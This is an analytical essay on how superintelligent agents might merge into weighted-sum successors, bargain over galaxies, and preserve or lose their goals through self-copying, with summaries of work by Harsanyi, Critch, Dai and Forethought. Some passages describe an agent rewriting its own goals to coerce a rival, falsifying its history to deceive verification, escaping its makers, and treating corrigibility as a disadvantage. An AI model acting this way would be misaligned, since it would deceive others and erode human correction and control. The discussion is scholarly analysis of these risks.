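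An agent could use the same technique to prove to a stranger what code it runs. It would build a copy of itself under the stranger's supervision, transfer its resources to the copy and shut down. So the transparency assumed in program games seems to require much the same technology as a merger. Program games and mergers also seem to allow the same wide range of outcomes, so a merger can enforce an agreement but doesn't determine which one the agents choose.

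### Why an efficient successor adds up utilities

John Harsanyi gave conditions under which the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of its makers' utility functions. The parties and the successor all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and they all use the same probabilities. Whenever every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the successor, and whenever every party prefers one of them, so does the successor. For two parties its utility function is then, up to a choice of scale,

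*U* = *w* × *U*(A) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(B)

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1.

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two people whose utilities are 2 and 0 in one world and 1 and 1 in another. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected utility of 1, so both are indifferent between the toss and (1, 1), and the group must be indifferent too. If the group also treats the two people alike, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, and a toss between them is as good as either. So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), and a group that meets these conditions cannot prefer the equal world for being equal.

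*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities for some choice of weight *w*, without first assuming that the successor maximises expected utility. Each policy the successor might follow corresponds to a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The successor could toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between any two policies, so it can also achieve every point on the straight line between them. The achievable region therefore has no dents. At any point on its outer edge, where neither party can gain without the other losing, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy at that point maximises the sum.

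### Dividing a hundred galaxies

Suppose A and B control 100 galaxies between them, and each wants galaxies for purposes that are useless to the other. If both utilities are linear, so that ten galaxies are worth ten times as much as one, a successor that gives *x* galaxies to A's purposes gets

*w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × (100 − *x*)

The weighted total rises with every extra galaxy for A if *w* is above 0.5 and falls if *w* is below it. A weight of 0.51 therefore gives A all 100 galaxies, while 0.49 gives them all to B. At exactly 0.5, the total is the same for every split, so even a tiny difference in the resources needed would determine who gets everything.

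Neither side would agree to a merger that was certain to leave it with nothing, so a fair deal needs a lottery over weights, such as even odds that the successor uses a weight of 1 or a weight of 0. Each side then gets 50 galaxies in expectation, which a linear agent values exactly as much as 50 galaxies for certain.

A successor that always splits the galaxies equally between two parties' goals can waste value. Suppose there are 100 galaxies and one goal will turn out to be 10% easier to serve, with even odds on which. An equal split gives the party with the easier goal the equivalent of 55 galaxies and the other party 50, so each expects 52.5 beforehand. A successor that gives the two goals equal weight devotes every galaxy to the easier one. Each party then has an even chance of getting the equivalent of 110 galaxies or nothing, so each expects 55.

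The need for a lottery led Dai to question the original proposal less than two months later. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same kind of goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or each convert half the universe. A successor that adds their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 91% for paperclips and 90% for staples, the successor will pursue paperclips, so the staple AI would gain nothing by merging and refuses. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal close to an even chance, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two options to the better one. Dai suggested that the standard theory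 of rationality, which was made for individuals, may not suit agents that represent groups.

A pseudonymous commenter on the Alignment Forum, cousin it, describes a way to keep the standard theory. The two AIs toss the coin to decide which successor to build, and either one is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. They need the coin only if the deal they want lies on a flat part of the region's outer edge, as every compromise does in the paperclip and linear galaxy cases.

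Whoever lost the toss would want to back out, as with a lottery for an indivisible prize. In Critch's model, the successor can make the toss itself when it starts work and then stick to the result. If the parties have handed over their resources by then, the loser has no means of contesting it.

No lottery is necessary if each side values *x* galaxies at √*x*, so that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. The successor then gives galaxies to A until one more would add equally to the weighted sum on either side:

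*x* / (100 − *x*) = (*w* / (1 − *w*))²

With a weight of 0.6, the right side is 2.25, so A gets about 69 galaxies and B about 31. Changing *w* slightly changes the division slightly, and the parties can reach any division by choosing *w*. With equal weights, each gets 50 galaxies, which are worth 7.07 to it. Tossing a coin for all 100 would be worth only 5 to each.

Critch suggests that parties with a flat edge could make the edge curve by altering their utilities very slightly. If both linear agents agreed to value *x* galaxies at *x*^0.99, a weight of 0.501 would give A about 60 galaxies. They would have to set the weight very precisely, because a weight of 0.51 would give A about 98.

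### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's result no longer applies if the parties disagree about probabilities. Dai shows what can go wrong when a successor averages their beliefs along with their goals. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs \$1, which would otherwise buy something worth 2, and each AI values the contents at 3. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each AI would expect 2.7 from trying its combination and would go ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from trying it, and try neither, so the AIs refuse to merge.

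Critch proves that an efficient successor handles disagreement differently. It uses A's beliefs to judge how well an action serves A's goal, and B's beliefs for B's goal. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor has observed so far, given the successor's own actions:

weight of A : weight of B = *w* × P(A) : (1 − *w*) × P(B)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that A and B gave to those observations. Influence therefore shifts to whoever predicted better.

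The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, with odds equal to the weights, to decide whether A's beliefs are true and A's utility counts, or B's beliefs are true and B's utility counts. Maximising the weighted sum is equivalent to maximising expected utility without knowing how the coin landed. An agent in that position would update its odds on the coin by Bayes's rule as evidence came in, and these odds are the shifting weights.

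In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to look red to the robot's sensors and 10% likely to look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always gives their values equal weight, it cuts the cake in half and each owner gets 20. Suppose instead that the weights start equal but shift with what the robot sees. If the cake looks red, the weights become 90:10 in Alice's favor, and she gets the whole cake because her weight is above two thirds. If it looks green, Bob gets the whole cake. Each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, which works like a bet between them, so both prefer it to an equal split. Under any fixed weights, at least one owner would expect less than 27.

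Over a long future, such bets could leave one party with almost nothing. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and the successor makes 100 observations, each of which A had given a probability of 60% and B had given 50%. The ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of 1.2 with each observation and ends at more than 80 million to one. B accepted these terms because it expected A to lose influence.

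The shift has a limit if A and B are universal learners like those described earlier. If translating between the programming languages behind their priors takes at most *c* bits in either direction, neither can outpredict the other by more than a factor of 2^*c*, however long the successor runs. But even a 20-bit translation allows a factor of about a million.

All this assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she shouldn't simply bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

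### Deals that must come before the answer

Some deals require the parties to be uncertain but don't require them to disagree. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that such deals are possible only until the uncertainty resolves. In its main example, the United States and China both know that one of them will gain a decisive advantage, but not which. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same.

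At even odds, each power finds the gamble exactly as good as 100 units for certain. Any deal that gives each of them more than 100 is therefore better for both, which leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 units as surplus for them to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

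Once one agent is certain to win, it has no reason to share anything. Waiting also reduces the surplus on average, because rational agents can't expect the odds to shift in a particular direction, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move back would increase it. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer the leader a large enough share to settle now, even though the leader may be tempted to wait for a stronger position.

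Linear agents gain nothing from this kind of deal, because they value a half chance of everything as much as half of everything. They can still trade if they care about different outcomes. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben hold 50 units each. There is a 10% chance that resources will turn out to do 100 times as much moral good by Ava's standards, while Ben values them equally either way. Ben promises Ava all his units if that happens, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's from 50 to 50.4. Ava can't do much better than double her expected value with Ben as her only partner, since he has only 50 units to trade.

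Unbounded compute would rule out some of the deals that Forethought discusses. For example, two agents that can compute anything would have no reason to bet on a mathematical conjecture that computation can settle, because both would already know the answer. Forethought mainly worries that people may bind themselves before they understand their own values. An ideal agent with a fixed utility function does not face this problem, but the human it serves might.

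### Goals that are hard to combine

Merging goals by taking a weighted sum of utility functions requires each party to have a utility function that can be written into the successor. Ideal agents meet this requirement by definition. A real agent's goals may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can read, and then nobody can work out from the weighted-sum rule what to build.

Agents might not need a formula to merge their goals. If they could isolate the parts of their networks that rank outcomes, they could train a successor on a weighted average of the two outputs. Self-improving agents might also make their goals explicit, since explicit goals are easier to protect from drift and to combine. If so, agents with simple, separable goals would have an advantage, because they could merge into powerful coalitions while others could not. The others, including humans, might then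 feel pressure to simplify their goals before they understood them. Something similar seems to have happened when royal marriages united whole countries, because a dynasty's interests were much easier to combine than a nation's.

Choosing the weights is itself a bargaining problem. Critch points out that a policy that serves A and ignores B is also Pareto optimal. Each party will insist on at least what it could get without a deal, so each has an incentive to exaggerate how much that is. Rational agents can end up fighting over the weights for the same reasons they fight over any other prize. Equal weights also don't mean equal treatment, because utility functions have no natural common scale. Doubling every number in A's utility function has the same effect as raising A's weight from one half to two thirds.

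The parties could narrow the dispute by agreeing on what happens if they fail to settle, for instance that a coin toss will give one of them everything. If there are 100 galaxies and each party's utility is the square root of the number it gets, the toss has an expected utility of 5 for each, the same as getting 25 galaxies for certain. Both would then prefer any division that gives each of them between 25 and 75 galaxies, but they would still have to agree on one.

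An agent's goal may also rule out a merger. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut down or change it and its successors. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that was not corrigible or that answered to different people, because the other AI would be placing its resources under the control of the corrigible AI's humans. Dai worried that such safety measures might put an AI at a competitive disadvantage.

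An agent that cares only about outcomes has no reason to object to its own replacement if the replacement will achieve more. The objection applies to agents with goals about who acts, or how. Those agents could still trade or sign treaties, but they would have to keep enforcing their agreements, which a merger would make unnecessary.

### Changing one's own goal to get a better deal

An agent normally has good reason to keep its goal. If it wants gardens, it will judge a switch to wanting libraries by whether the switch would lead to more gardens, and normally it wouldn't. But changing its goal can help if others can see the goal and respond to it. Steve Omohundro, who studied the drives that many kinds of AI systems would share, observed in 2008 that an agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, because an opponent who could see this might not dare to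 attack.

Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide 100 galaxies, and both get nothing if they fail. A rewrites its utility function so that any share below 80 is as bad as nothing, and shows B the change. B's best option is now to accept 20. A has gained by the standards of its old goal. Just acting tough would not have worked, because B would have suspected a bluff. If B makes the same change at the same time, they both get nothing, as in any other commitment race.

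The technology that allows agents to merge could make this worse, because A could use a supervised rebuild to prove that its new goal is genuine. B might insist on bargaining over A's original goal, reconstructed from records or simulations. But A may be clever enough to falsify its history.

A series of such changes can leave an agent with goals very different from its original ones. Suppose A, which wants gardens, merges goals with B, which wants libraries, and both now value the two equally. They then meet a more powerful agent, C, which loves libraries and hates gardens, and which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If peace would bring enough extra libraries, accepting looks better than fighting by the goal A and B now share. A then works to destroy gardens, even though it had good reasons for each change at the time.

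A could have protected itself by including a rule in the first change that barred any later change unless it also served A's original goal. But B would then have had less reason to trust A's new concern for libraries.

Merging goals challenges the assumption of perfect alignment, because an agent can serve its current goal faithfully at every step and still end up with a goal that the original agent would have hated. It is then hard to predict the far future from the agent's original goal without also knowing which rivals it will meet. The problem is worst when many equally advanced agents compete and even a small disadvantage is fatal. Unless they can agree on limits, they may give up nearly everything they first cared about for whatever goal best attracts allies. A singleton has no rivals, so it lacks this reason to change its goal.

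### How much of each goal a compromise can satisfy

Agents that do merge, or strike an equivalent bargain, may get nearly everything they want or very little. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), this depends largely on how quickly the value of extra resources falls off for each party. The table gives the value of a share of the 100 galaxies, as a percentage of the value of having them all:

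| How the party values galaxies | 1 galaxy | 50 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 1% | 50% |
| By their square root | 10% | 71% |
| Fully satisfied by one | 100% | 100% |

The largest gains come when only one party is easy to satisfy. Forethought gives the example of a world where most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

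Even linear agents can gain from merging if the same resources can serve both goals. In Forethought's example, one view values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, and they agree to create beings who have both. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and a galaxy of such beings gives each side 80% of the value it would get from a galaxy designed for its goal alone. Filling every galaxy this way is worth as much to each side as 80 galaxies designed for its goal alone, compared with the 50 it would get from an equal split. The parties also don't need a lottery, since the successor will choose this option as long as it gives each side's goal a weight between 0.2 and 0.8.

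Forethought doubts that linear views will often find such options. If each view wants matter arranged in one very specific way, a mixture may give each side only 30% of what it wants, in which case splitting the galaxies between them is better. Superficial similarity between two views doesn't help and may hurt. Two groups that want the universe filled with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

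Agents with a linear view who start with 1% of the resources can therefore expect to achieve only about 1% of what they want, and a view that nobody with power holds at the time of the bargain may not be realized at all. So Forethought treats a concentration of power as a serious obstacle to reaching a good outcome through compromise.

Threats could also make the outcome bad, because many moral views weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. If one galaxy full of suffering cancels out 20 good galaxies, carrying out threats in 5 of 100 galaxies is enough to outweigh the other 95. A merger would stop its members from threatening one another afterwards, but it would not undo threats they had made while bargaining. If agent A had won a weight of 0.9 in the joint goal by threatening what agent B cares about most, a perfectly aligned successor would keep honouring that weight for as long as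 it existed.

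## One agent spreading copies of itself across the universe

An agent that has merged with its rivals, or never had any, doesn't need to compromise on its goal. It can still lose that goal as it spreads through space if its copies develop different goals. Whether the far future contains one goal or many may therefore depend on how reliably the copies can preserve the original goal.

### What limits the size of an agent

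The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when everyone could work as an independent contractor and let market prices coordinate them. He answered that people who contract with each other bear the costs of finding one another, agreeing on terms and handling the paperwork, so it is often cheaper to put many jobs under one management. But then why has no single firm absorbed the whole economy?

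Large organisations have coordination costs too. Departments and managers use resources for their own ends, and this can go on for years because there are no market prices inside the firm to reveal the waste. Competition limits it, because a firm that loses too much to infighting eventually loses its customers to a better-run rival. Empires have similar problems. More territory brings more resources, which pay for larger armies, which take more territory. Nothing physical stops this loop, yet large empires have mostly collapsed because of their internal politics. Writing, law, bureaucracy and the telegraph helped people act together, and larger states followed.

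By the same reasoning, if advanced agents eventually learn everything there is to know about keeping their parts aligned, and size still brings physical advantages, then how easily the best-coordinated agents can keep their parts working together will determine how large agents become. The main obstacle is distance. The parts of an agent that occupied everything within reach could not consult one another for billions of years. The agent would have to get each copy right before launch, and the copy would have to stay faithful on its own while it took control of whole galaxies.

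If an agent can make copies that keep its goals, nothing limits its growth, and a single agent comes to dominate everything within reach. If it can't, its descendants drift apart, and the universe fills with regions that pursue different goals. Faster drift makes these regions smaller. This is true of bad goals as well as good ones. To fill the universe with paperclips, a machine that escaped its makers and wanted only paperclips would have to keep its copies aligned with that goal, which is the same problem its makers failed to solve when they built it.

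The assumption that size is an advantage is weaker for galaxies than for countries. An empire can move troops from a quiet border to a threatened one. A call for help between galaxies a million light years apart takes a million years to arrive, and the fleet needs at least another million to respond. Distant territory therefore adds little to an agent's defence. But an agent with a linear goal wants the territory anyway, because a second galaxy full of gardens is worth as much to it as the first.

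Perfect copying also doesn't reduce the number of goals. If ten agents with different goals set out from ten places and each copies itself perfectly, all ten goals survive, each in its own large region. One agent can dominate only if it starts without rivals, or if it defeats or merges with the rivals it has.

Some goals would make perfect copies of an agent into rivals. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the example of digital copies of a human brain, which could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Similarly, a perfect copy of an agent that wants to be in charge would want to be in charge itself. The argument for one dominant agent therefore works only if the agent's goal is about the state of the world, such as having as many gardens as possible, so that every copy wants the same outcome.

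### How faithful each copying has to be

Suppose an agent spreads in hops of 10 light years, and each new colony sends out the next expedition. To spread 10 billion light years it needs a billion copyings in a row. If each copying has an independent chance ε of changing the goal, the chance that the goal survives *N* copyings is

(1 − ε)^*N* ≈ e^(−ε*N*)

For a 90% chance of survival over a billion copyings, ε has to be about 1 in 10 billion. In general, if each hop has length *L*, a line of copies travels an average distance of about *L*/ε before its goal first changes, so this is roughly the distance over which goals stay uniform. With hops of 10 light years, the results are:

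| Chance of a change per copying | Average distance before a change (light years) | Chance of surviving 10 billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 billion | 90% |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, and 10 million light years is far enough to reach Andromeda and a few dozen smaller nearby galaxies.

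The online essay *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* uses a 99% success rate as its example of moderately difficult alignment. At that rate, half of all lines of copies have changed their goal after 69 rounds of copying, or 690 light years. The essay concludes that an AI that wants to shape the far future may have to devote an excessive amount of resources to making its copies more reliable.

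Longer hops would make the task easier. If expeditions flew a million light years at a time, from one galaxy to another, they would cover the same distance with 10,000 rounds of copying, and an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 would be enough for a 90% chance. But each expedition would have to keep its goal intact through a million years of flight.

These figures assume that goals change only during copying. If goals also change as an agent thinks and learns, the original agent and any colony that never sends anyone out will drift too. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goal for 10 billion years, an agent would need a yearly risk of goal change of about 1 in 100 billion.

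Even if the original goal has a 90% chance of surviving, many copies could end up with different goals. Suppose the agent settles 10²⁰ stars and copies itself once for each. At an error rate of 1 in 10 billion, about 10 billion copies would be faulty, and each could found a lineage with its own goal. Neighbouring colonies that kept the original goal might contain most of these lineages. An error in one of the first few copies is much less likely but would do far more damage, because every later colony in that line would inherit it.

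The formula also assumes that each copying carries an independent risk of error, which an agent might be able to avoid. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction to a 2013 paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. He argues that the risk of catastrophic failure should not recur independently with each self-modification. Testing a successor on sample problems leaves this kind of risk, but a mathematical proof doesn't, because if its axioms are true, the thousandth step is as safe as the first. If the only risk were a 10% chance of a flaw in the axioms, the agent would have a 90% chance of keeping its goal whether it copied itself once or a billion times.

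A flaw might also leave the universe uniform if every copy has it and it affects them all in the same way. The copies could then go on agreeing with one another about a goal that the original never had.

### The case for near-perfect copies

Forethought argues that once AGI exists, it will be technically feasible to preserve a detailed goal without loss and to build institutions that pursue it for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Forethought does not claim that anyone will choose to do this. The argument requires only about human-level AI, not unlimited computation.

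An agent can easily preserve its goal by storing many copies of it, because the chance that random damage changes most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes can make the error rate arbitrarily small while increasing storage by only a constant factor. The agent can protect computation in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* steps then takes about *w* log *w* steps. These methods fail if a meteorite destroys a whole computer, because it damages every bit at once, but the agent can keep more copies elsewhere.

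Voting could help preserve the goal itself. Suppose each new colony takes its goal from the majority of several separately made copies, and each copy has a 1% chance of having changed. With 3 copies, the majority is wrong at most 3 times in 10,000. With 13, it is wrong about once in 60 billion, which is better than a billion copyings require. So a 99% success rate per copy may be good enough if each colony uses 13 copies instead of one.

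Adding copies keeps lowering the risk of goal drift only if the copies fail independently. If there is a 1 in a million chance that one flaw or persuasive argument changes all the copies together, no number of copies brings the risk below 1 in a million, and goals stay uniform over only about 10 million light years. Extra copies easily prevent independent random drift, so the predictions depend on how often copies drift together.

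Shared drift could come from learning. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change its goals in response to what it learns, as people do. Forethought suggests several ways for an institution to protect itself:

- It can preserve whole minds along with written rules. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would think of a new technology, but a preserved mind could answer such questions.
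- For an important decision, it can start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case.
- It can start several such copies and give them the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the original goal is influencing them.
- It can reset its ordinary workers often to a state that it has tested thoroughly, and have versions that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.

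If an argument still turned AI systems against the goal, a sufficiently cautious institution could train a simple system to recognise the argument and stop it from reaching anyone else. The institution could also stop doing philosophy altogether. Forethought adds that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be a moral catastrophe if the minds are sentient.

For an institution with a complicated goal, Forethought favours having one central authority interpret the goal while everyone else tries to do what that authority wants. The distance between galaxies makes this impossible, so each colony would need its own interpreters, and two colonies might decide an unforeseen case differently. Forethought suggests sending every expedition the same procedure for settling such differences, in case the colonies ever meet.

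But colonies could correct each other instead of relying on the centre. Colonies 10 light years apart can exchange messages every 20 years and compare their goals. Comparing only with neighbours would be risky, because goals could change gradually across a region, as dialects do, until colonies at opposite ends had very different goals even though each colony's were similar to its neighbours'. Checking against a stored copy of the original goals would prevent this, as long as every colony interpreted them in the same way.

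Human empires are also a weaker guide to how long AI regimes would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it, which could not happen to a government with no outside rivals. Other regimes have fallen when a ruler died, when a new technology favoured different values, or when their own soldiers turned on them. AI systems need not die, and an army of an AI's own faithful copies would have no soldiers with other loyalties. But Forethought reports one estimate that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if people did not age, so removing one cause of instability may not achieve much unless the others are removed too.

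Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. The weakest step is keeping the AI systems aligned, since Forethought has no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift.

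It lists three things that could end even a dominant institution: an encounter with an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. Aliens are the most likely to upset an otherwise stable society, but Forethought estimates that the first sighting is probably billions of years away.

Forethought also suggests that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all reach similar conclusions wherever they started, for instance because there are moral truths to discover. Only institutions that refused to reflect could then keep an arbitrary goal. Goals across the universe would be fairly uniform even if copying were unreliable, because copies whose goals had been changed by errors would eventually reach similar conclusions too.

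### When the same words come to mean different things

A goal can change in practice even if its wording stays the same. Suppose an agent wants to protect living things, and its copies in two galaxies each find self-reproducing machines. One copy decides that the machines are alive and leaves their star intact. The other decides that they aren't and takes their star apart for energy. Both copies have the original instructions, and neither has miscalculated. With more computation, they could learn how the machines work, but not whether "living" was meant to include them.

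Most goals that anyone would want to preserve don't assign a value to every possible outcome. They refer to things such as people, freedom or nature, and an agent may later find that the world doesn't divide into those categories. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An ideal agent avoids it by definition, because its utility function already gives a number to every possible outcome.

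In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy argues that no goal can survive such changes for long. His example is the American idea of liberty, which may have been clear in the 18th century but has become ambiguous, and in some ways harmful, because it succeeded in changing society. An agent that rebuilt whole galaxies would undermine the assumptions behind its goal much faster. Tivy concludes that stable values are impossible and that agents have to keep adapting theirs to reality.

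That seems too strong. An agent can choose not to make changes that would confuse it, which is Forethought's case of deliberate stagnation. It can also settle doubtful cases in advance and send its rulings with the goal. Even an arbitrary ruling would keep the copies in agreement if all of them had it. An agent with unlimited computation and no rivals could spend a long time working through imaginable cases before launching any copies, though cases that depend on facts it hasn't yet observed might still surprise it.

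### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A proof that the next copy will be faithful would remove the recurring risk, but the agent can't simply accept whatever a successor with the same axioms proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) gives the example of a machine that may act only once it has verified a certain statement. If its assistant reports a proof, the machine has to check that proof line by line, although it already knows that the proof will pass. An agent couldn't feasibly check every proof from a colony in another galaxy this way.

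Weaver shows that letting the machine act whenever it can prove that a proof exists isn't enough to fix the problem. The machine might be able to prove that, for each day, there is a proof that its successor will be safe on that day, and still be unable to prove that the successor will be safe every day. Weaver's solution adds the idea of an assertible statement, meaning one with a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, so an agent allowed to act on assertible statements could rely on a successor that uses the same system. However, the system has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true, because such a rule would produce a contradiction.

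Another response is to give each successor weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a sequence of agents in which each can prove that its successor's axioms are consistent only because they are weaker than its own. The first agent could begin with a billion extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is consistent, and each successor could have one fewer than its predecessor. That would be enough to cross 10 billion light years in short hops, but the last colony would have none left to justify a successor. Trusting successors without justification brings back the risk that each colony might leave the real project to the next, forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* demonstrates this endless delay in one logical model.

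Agents that reason with probabilities can escape the obstacle, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013, because they don't need certainty about their successors. He didn't show that such agents would in fact preserve their goals. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. Other results cover narrower cases:

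- Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a particular causal structure.
- *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited result for logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not had time to settle. It also stresses that a good theory has to cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict in detail, since trusting someone fully predictable is easy.
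- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the logics of knowledge and belief behind most models of agency become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

An agent that relies on high probability instead of proof can lose its goal over long distances. It may be reasonable for an agent that is 99.9999% sure of each copy to make the next one, but if the remaining doubt reflects a separate risk at each step, its goal lasts only about 10 million light years on average.

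*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no program can certify improvements for every possible agent and every proposed modification. It relates this to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. An agent can do without a universal certifier by accepting only designs it can check, though it will reject some that would have been better. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that if the process that chooses successors is itself revised, the new process may apply different standards, so the agent has to establish its guarantees again.

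These results are less of a problem for an ideal agent. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no reason to build a cleverer successor, so it can make an exact copy of itself. The obstacle remains, because the copy uses the same axioms. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that trusting a successor is much the same problem as trusting one's own future self, so an agent that can't justify making a copy can't justify relying on itself tomorrow either. The obstacle also limits only what the original can prove, and a faithful copy will stay faithful even if no one has proved that it will.

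### Messy minds and internal factions

Real agents may not be able to copy their goals so neatly. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* describes a hypothetical AI that wants paperclips and runs on a large neural network. It could run much faster on new hardware, but only if it changed the network's structure. Even if it converts the network automatically, retrains it and looks for neurons that respond to paperclips, it can't be sure that the new network has the same goals.

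One commenter replies that an agent shouldn't build messy designs if they are too hard to align. The essay's author answers that agents may have to give up some capability to get readable designs, and that this loss might remain a fixed share of their resources for a very long time. A lone agent could accept the loss, but the AI in the story has competitors that copy themselves recklessly, so it has to cut a two-day check on its successor to less than two hours.

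An agent with no competitors may face conflict among its own parts. According to Palladium, minds and governments hold together only while they act against outside resistance. A singleton has no outside enemy, so its parts would compete for control, as armies, agencies and powerful cities do within a state. The resulting wars would destroy any value that didn't help someone win. Even parts that agreed on ultimate aims would have incompatible practical interests. One might want to build with heavy industry and another with self-replicating machines, and each might need the other's space and materials.

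This describes human institutions reasonably well, because their members have careers and ambitions of their own. It applies much less to perfectly aligned copies. A copy that wants as many gardens as possible doesn't want to keep a galaxy that another copy would use better. The two might disagree about which of them would use it better because they have seen different evidence, but then sharing the evidence would help both.

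Palladium also argues that Gödel's and Löb's theorems seem to prevent any reasoning system from fully modelling its own consequences, and that attempts to build agents that could reliably cooperate with their own copies ran into this limit. Yet Löb's theorem also allows two FairBots to cooperate. The theorems rule out some kinds of certainty an agent could have about itself, but they don't show that every large agent must fall apart.

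Even with perfect copies, an agent spread over many galaxies would hardly be a singleton in the strict sense of one decision-making agency. Its colonies could not vote or obey a central command, but they could still follow a common plan if the original agent had worked out in advance what each should do for every observation it might make. With unlimited computation, each copy could also reconstruct that plan itself. Real copies, with limited computation, would have to rely on general instructions, and would sometimes duplicate one another's work or leave a job undone because each assumed another was doing it.

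Goals may eventually stop changing even if copying is imperfect. Forethought observes that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. The same holds for a lineage that drifts as it spreads. One of its colonies may eventually reach a design that copies itself almost perfectly, and it would then keep whatever goal it had at the time. The universe would then contain many regions with different goals, as the argument from coordination costs predicts for unreliable copying, but most of those goals might have stopped changing long before.

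## Many agents competing to expand

Even if every agent and all its copies keep their goals perfectly, competition could decide which goals shape the far future. Agents whose goals help them expand might end up with nearly all the resources, leaving the others with almost none to use for their own goals.

The spread of farming is a human precedent. Farming got more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered the foragers they fought for territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this if anyone could have chosen for the whole world. "Evolutionary future" is his term for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

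Assadi thinks competition looks weak today partly because technology changes too fast for the most competitive practices to displace the rest. Agents with unlimited computation would presumably run out of technology to discover, and the most competitive practices would then have enough time to displace the others.

### How small differences in growth add up

Suppose A and B start with equal resources. A puts everything into growth, while B puts in 99% and spends the other 1% on gardens, which it values for their own sake. B then grows at 99% of A's rate. By the time A has doubled 1,000 times, B has doubled 990 times and holds 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, of what A holds. In general, if B spends a share *s* on gardens, then after A has doubled *n* times B has this fraction of A's resources:

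2^(−*sn*)

Nothing in the physical universe can double 1,000 times. An agent that began as a single atom would need about 266 doublings to reach 10⁸⁰ atoms, roughly the number in the observable universe. At that point B would still hold 16% as much as A. If B had spent 10% on gardens instead of 1%, it would hold only about a hundred-millionth as much as A.

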